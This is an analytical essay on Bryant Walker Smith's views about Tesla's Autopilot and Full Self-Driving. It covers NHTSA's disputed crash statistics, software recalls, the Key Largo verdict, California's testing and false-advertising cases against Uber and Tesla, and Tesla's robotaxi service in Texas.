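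If the drop was real, he saw three possible explanations. Autopilot might be incredibly safe. Tesla might have fixed some serious fault in its cars at about the same time, which he doubted. Or other safety features might have caused the drop, since Tesla had added automatic emergency braking and blind spot warning about half a year before Autopilot. Those features can work without Autopilot and may not lead drivers to look away.

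Nobody could have found the explanation without the data. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the firm asked for it. The firm's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) showed that NHTSA had counted crashes from before Autosteer while leaving out many of the miles.

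For many cars, Tesla did not supply the mileage at which it installed Autosteer. It supplied the last reading before installation, the next reading after it, or neither. NHTSA ignored any miles driven between those two readings.

| Mileage data for the cars | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
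| Readings before and after, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The bottom row produces NHTSA's figures of 1.3 and 0.8, but it includes 18 early crashes in cars for which NHTSA counted no early miles. In the second row, the readings differ by about 59 million miles, nearly as many as NHTSA counted for the whole fleet before Autosteer.

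Only the first row has complete data, and there the rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21. This does not establish that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous, because the row covers only 13 percent of the cars and Quality Control Systems Corp. would not vouch for the accuracy of even that data. Peter Bishop, a safety engineer whose message appears in Morgan (2019), *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, had found 13 percent fewer collision claims with Autopilot but no significant change in injury claims.

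The 40 percent claim had no sound basis, and the true effect remained unknown. Smith's arithmetic had given him good reason to be suspicious, but his complaint about secrecy was more important. NHTSA had withheld the data, saying that releasing them could cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". "The lesson here is a need for candor," Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Agency Might Have Overstated Tesla Autopilot's Safety Impact*, and he meant regulators and politicians as well as companies.

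### A recall nobody has to drive to

Smith (2024) argued in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that when Tesla and others correct an unreasonable risk to safety by sending software to cars, the correction is a recall, although some people had suggested otherwise. Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds such a risk to notify NHTSA and correct it, whether by mechanical repair or by software. An update that improves a car that is already reasonably safe is not a recall. Smith added that an easy fix does not mean the danger was minor.

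He preferred to distinguish "physical" from "virtual" recalls, as he had since 2012. Virtual recalls spare owners a trip to the dealer, and he expected their completion rates to approach "an astounding 100 percent". He was right about the Autopilot recall. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, as remedied by the end of 2025. But NHTSA doubted whether the update worked, which the completion rate doesn't measure.

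Smith also saw that remote fixes would force faster decisions. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault may have to choose within seconds whether to disable the feature, limit it, or leave it on until a fix is ready. It must then decide how long to test the fix.

### A tiny agency and fifty states

NHTSA needs people who understand the software to oversee such decisions, and it has few of them. Smith told senators in 2026 that the agency's whole staff would be about the size of one Amazon warehouse's, and that its automated driving team has fewer workers than a single McDonald's. He called the Trump administration's cuts to that team inexplicable and devastating. Even before the cuts, he wrote, the agency routinely missed congressional deadlines and declined to carry out NTSB recommendations.

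In his testimony, Smith asked for experts in specific technologies and for "hackers" in the best sense, people who can take a system apart and notice what is missing. Such a person might have asked in 2017 why 14,260 Teslas had 15 recorded crashes but no recorded miles.

He did not want a stronger NHTSA to displace the states. The industry argues that a single federal rule would bring certainty, improve safety and help American companies compete abroad. This argument has some merit, because the same software runs in every state, and a company facing fifty sets of rules may launch later and in fewer places. If its cars are safer than human drivers, that delay leads to more deaths.

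Smith answered that a law overriding the states could instead bring years of litigation over what it meant. On safety, he relied on the states' power over unsafe vehicles, and he denied that federalism holds American companies back abroad. Different state rules also give companies a choice. Some prefer California for its certainty and others prefer Texas for its flexibility. Waymo has worked in both, which is good evidence that a rich company can cope with the variety but weaker evidence that a small one can. He also compared local control to a steam valve, because communities that can restrict automated vehicles are less likely to explode in anger at them.

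He argued that "telling US DOT what to do" and giving it the money to do it would help more than telling states what not to do.

The House bill he was discussing deals almost entirely with automated driving systems, so it would do little about inattentive drivers using Autopilot. Juries may be the state power that matters most for those drivers. Smith told the senators that state juries push manufacturers to keep up with new technology when federal standards fall behind. A jury in Miami had recently put that kind of pressure on a manufacturer.

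### Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, a year after Smith's post, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

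This was Smith's hypothetical pedestrian. Whatever Tesla had told McGee about paying attention, it had told Benavides Leon and Angulo nothing.

At the trial in July 2025, Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. It added that no technology on the market in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Tesla had already won two trials in California by blaming the driver, according to TTNews' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, replied that other manufacturers were already blocking their systems on unsuitable roads. She said McGee had trusted the car as his copilot and expected it to stop for obstacles.

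The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back automotive safety. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla also said that a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs interpreted the agreement differently.

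Smith cited the case to senators in 2026 mainly as an example of how companies treat safety data. For years Tesla had insisted it did not have key data about the crash. An independent expert then recovered the data from a module in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had this "collision snapshot" on its servers. Smith called such companies "at best, sloppy". He added that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts would have required arbitration.

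Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data were there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. But in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, which they said deter useful innovation. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objected to punishing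 Tesla at all when the jury had held the driver primarily responsible.

A coalition of business groups argued against the idea Smith had defended in the Senate. In the brief listed in U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), they urged the court not to let product liability law require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. On that view, a jury could not have faulted Tesla in 2018 for lacking General Motors' head tracking unless most other manufacturers already had it.

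## May a company call a car "self-driving" when a human must watch the road?

Smith thinks a company should not call a car self-driving while a human must supervise it. The name can encourage a driver to believe the car drives itself, and a driver who believes that has less reason to watch the road. The name also matters legally. A company developing a self-driving car on California's roads must follow the state's testing rules, and a company selling a driver assistance system may not advertise it as something more.

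### Uber's loophole

In December 2016 Uber began running its test cars in San Francisco without a permit. California required one for testing "autonomous technology", which its statute defined as technology with the "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human. Uber's cars still needed a human to monitor them, so Uber argued that the statute did not cover them and that it did not need a permit, just as Tesla did not need one for Autopilot.

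Smith had pointed out this drafting problem when Nevada was writing its regulations, and again when California modeled its statute on them. In Stanford CIS's *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*, he granted that an attorney could argue Uber was reading the letter of the law correctly. In his own post, which Robohub republished, he called Uber's argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable."

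The legislature had written rules for testing, but on Uber's reading those rules would not have applied to any test car. This is a strong argument against that reading, because courts try not to interpret a statute in a way that leaves a whole part of it without effect.

It is weaker as a basis for punishment, because people are entitled to clear notice of what the law forbids. Smith listed possible penalties ranging from license points to a misdemeanor charge for defying an injunction, and conceded that some might fit Uber's conduct poorly. He also listed revoking the cars' registrations, which the DMV soon did.

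He was defending a law that he partly disliked. When California proposed an earlier set of rules for self-driving cars, he called them "great news for Texas" and said California was "leading in the wrong direction" (Stanford CIS's *California's New Self-Driving Car Rules Are Great for Texas*). In his post on Uber he repeated that California's regulations unduly limited testing, but he thought the state had the right to set them, and Uber did not have to test there.

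### Was Tesla testing too?

Uber's comparison with Tesla had some merit. Both companies relied on a human to supervise the car, and both collected data to improve their systems. In 2016, Smith gave two reasons for treating them differently. The first was that Uber called its vehicles self-driving and Tesla did not. The second was that Uber's cars were on the road to develop and demonstrate the technology, while Tesla's were mainly taking their occupants somewhere.

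The first reason was already out of date when Smith wrote his post. Two months earlier, in October 2016, Tesla had published a video titled "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Teslas", in which it told viewers that "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Tesla also started using the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" that year. Smith's distinction was reasonable for Autopilot, the software customers were using, but he was wrong about how Tesla described its cars.

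By December 2021 Tesla had given a "beta" version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to selected customers. Five years to the day after criticizing Uber, Smith argued that Tesla was now the one testing without following California's rules. His argument has four premises:

1. Tesla is developing an automated driving system. The name "full self-driving" states the goal, and "beta" states how far the work has come.
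2. Tesla is testing that system on public roads. Musk had written that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA", and gave this as the reason for a public beta.
3. Tesla tests it partly through customers it has chosen. California's law allows this, since test drivers may be employees, contractors or "other persons designated by the manufacturer".
4. Tesla tells these customers to supervise the car closely. It warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to be ready to act immediately. The law likewise requires test drivers to monitor the vehicle and be able to take over.

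Smith concluded that FSD could drive without human monitoring, but not yet safely. He compared it to a child who can drive a car, a comparison he acknowledged was imperfect. On this reading, even the awkward statutory definition fits FSD, because "capability" does not have to mean safe capability.

Tesla had told the DMV in a letter that FSD was a level 2 driver assistance feature. Smith agreed that it functioned as one, but he thought the testing rules should depend on what Tesla was trying to build. SAE's standard also classifies a feature under test by its design, although he acknowledged that the edition cited in California's regulations did not include this explicitly.

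Tesla's best reply is that the manufacturer assigns the automation level, and Tesla had chosen level 2. But it had told its customers something different from what it told the DMV.

Widen and Koopman (2021) reached a similar conclusion three months before Smith in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, arguing that the beta's actual capabilities made it level 3 or 4. Smith's argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on FSD working well.

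Later events weakened his third premise the most. Tesla eventually offered the beta to every buyer of FSD, and it is a stretch to say that a company has "designated" all its customers as test drivers. The wider release would have made "testing" a less natural word for what Tesla was doing, but it might not have freed Tesla from the rules, because California also regulates the deployment of automated vehicles.

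The DMV looked into the technology and had Tesla demonstrate it. Tesla first tried to keep away three of the DMV's consultants, including Smith. According to CarExpert's *Tesla demos full self driving technology to US regulator*, a Tesla policy manager complained that the three had made negative public statements about the company and that nobody had assured Tesla that "their bias does not influence DMV's treatment of Tesla." By then Smith had publicly argued that the testing rules applied to FSD, so Tesla had a reason to object to him as a neutral adviser. But the case the DMV eventually brought was about advertising.

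### An umbrella called a parachute

Smith criticized the name most harshly in October 2020, when he said that calling the system "Autopilot" was bad enough, but that "full self-driving" went beyond the misleading and irresponsible to "something that could be called fraudulent" (Stanford CIS's *Tesla 'full self-driving' vehicles can't drive themselves*). In his 2021 post, he used the milder phrase "very misleading".

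The difference matters because fraud generally requires a company to know that what it says is false, or not to care, while an advertisement can mislead without either. The best evidence of what Tesla knew came from its dealings with the DMV. Smith called Tesla's emails to the agency "cringe-worthy" because its engineers and lawyers were playing down the expectations that its marketing was inflating. In the same article, Stanford CIS's *Tesla Tells Two Stories About Self-Driving Vehicle Timeline*, he said other industry terms were mushy but "full" was not. The word strengthens the claim, as "completely" does when a doctor says you are completely healthy.

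In July 2025 he compared FSD to an umbrella, telling Ecarma (2025), in *Tesla is in the kiddie pool*, that calling an umbrella a parachute would only make it "a really dangerous umbrella". An umbrella works in the rain, but the name "parachute" invites someone to misuse it. Likewise, FSD can be a useful driver assistance system and still be dangerous to a person who takes its name literally.

Smith's fullest treatment of the question is *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, a 45-page article dated August 1, 2025, a week after the DMV's hearing against Tesla ended. Smith (2025) sets out to document a consensus among developers and regulators that a car is "self-driving" only if the person using it is free to ignore the road. He includes Tesla in that consensus. This is the part of his thesis most damaging to Tesla, because if the company also uses the term in this sense, it cannot easily claim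 that the word is vague.

Uber is an awkward example for Smith because it called its cars self-driving while they still needed safety drivers. He could answer that Uber was naming the system it hoped to build. Tesla has defended the name "Full Self-Driving" in the same way, but it sold the system under that name to the drivers who had to supervise it, whereas Uber paid people to supervise its cars.

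Expert usage also does not establish what buyers think, so it can show that a name is wrong but not that it misled anyone. Tesla's defense concentrated on whether buyers were misled.

### The California case

The DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021 and filed accusations against its manufacturer and dealer licenses in November 2023. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat."

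Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had let the company use them, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023)). In June 2024 its lawyers also argued that Tesla's many disclosures told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" meant the car would be able to drive itself after future software updates (Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024)). Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, refused to dismiss the case.

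Tesla may have helped its defense against the advertising charge by pointing to future updates, but it also conceded Smith's first premise about testing. Either the name describes what the cars will become, in which case Tesla is developing an automated driving system, or FSD is only a driver assistance feature and the name is wrong. The DMV had a smaller problem, because it said Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, while Smith's testing argument depended on their having the "capability" to do so. Both can be right only if the testing law covers cars that can drive themselves but do it badly.

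At the five-day hearing in July 2025, the DMV used Smith as an expert witness on "the language of driving automation". In a filing that Electrek quoted, the DMV cited his seat on SAE's committee and his almost 14 years of involvement with that language in industry and government.

The judge ruled for the DMV on both names. She found that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. She called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The second finding is very close to Smith's thesis.

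She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licenses for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturer's suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

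Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and in February 2026 the California DMV confirmed that it would not impose a suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). In January Tesla had also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. These changes did not go as far as Smith's position would require. The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a name that contradicts itself if "self-driving" means that nobody has to pay attention.

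Tesla also sued the DMV, alleging in a complaint dated February 13, 2026, that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser and had never proved that consumers were confused. Tesla filed the suit in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

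### Are buyers really confused?

The best case for Tesla is that the people who use FSD know what it is, even if the public might be confused. *California Law Tries To Force Tesla To Rename 'FSD' Product*, a blog post, makes this argument even though its author gave the software an "F". Tesla's language at the time of sale was explicit, and a buyer who turned on the beta had to agree that it needed constant supervision. The software also made so many mistakes that anyone who treated it as self-driving would have crashed on almost every trip, and hundreds of thousands of owners were not treating it that way.

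Some owners agree. One told KTVU, in *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*, that you still need both hands on the wheel or you get a strike. Tesla said that "not one single customer" had come forward in the DMV's case.

This argument has merit, but part of it depends on the software being bad. The blog post itself said drivers might stop watching as FSD improved, despite all the warnings. Clicking through a screen also does not prove a driver has understood it. Electrek, a harsh critic of Tesla's marketing, reported that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If that is right, a very large number of buyers misunderstood the product, even though most understood it.

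The law may not require proof that particular buyers were confused. A newer California statute, which the blog post quotes, forbids a manufacturer to name a level 2 feature in a way that would lead "a reasonable person" to believe that the car can function as an autonomous vehicle. That test depends on how a hypothetical reader would understand the language. The post's author expected Tesla to get around the statute with small wording changes, such as making FSD stand for "Future Self-Driving". Tesla's addition of "(Supervised)" to the name was more honest than that.

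In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). It did so because the buyers lacked proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court ruled only on whether the buyers could sue together, not on whether the advertising was misleading. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

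The free speech defense adds little to the rest of Tesla's case. The First Amendment gives advertising some protection, but not if it is misleading, so a court would still have to decide whether the names misled people. Tesla's complaint about delay is fairer, because the DMV let it build a brand for years before objecting, although the delay does not make the brand accurate.

### "There is no rollout"

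In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in about 20 Model Y cars that it called robotaxis. An employee rode in each car, though not in the driver's seat. Musk announced a successful launch, but Smith told Ecarma, "There is no rollout." He described the service as a heavily supervised demonstration, with safety drivers on board and remote staff who might be able to control the cars.

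He compared it to climbing a mountain with a rope and harness, and deploying without safety drivers to climbing with neither. He said Tesla was right to supervise the cars, but thought it had kept its employee out of the driver's seat more for "optics" than for safety. Successful rides did not impress him, because no single ride can show that a system is safe, though one can show that it is unsafe. He wanted to see a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough, and doubted that Tesla had one it should be confident in.

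His description of Austin was accurate but is now out of date. By August 2026 the fleet there appeared to be driving without supervision, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla put its unsupervised miles at 380,000 in late July and more than a million by September 3.

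On September 3 Tesla also put the Cybercab into service in Austin. The two-seat car has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over the driving in the usual way. By November it was running in Dallas too, and Tesla was using Model Ys in six other cities in Texas and Florida (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Tesla has also started selling the Cybercab to "select customers" (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). Smith holds that companies drive automated vehicles, so in his view Tesla would still be the driver of a Cybercab that somebody else owned.

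NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day the Cybercab entered service. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal safety standard, although it has no conventional brake pedal or mirrors. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks for the process and data behind that certification, and asks how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 cars.

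Two of Smith's doubts remain relevant. Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean that no safety monitor is in the car, which leaves open how closely remote staff are watching. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla announced the figure in December 2026 without specifying whether it included supervised trips or earlier testing. Waymo had passed 200 million miles. Even ten million driverless miles would be too few to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

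Smith's description does still fit Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules mean that a driver supervises every car.
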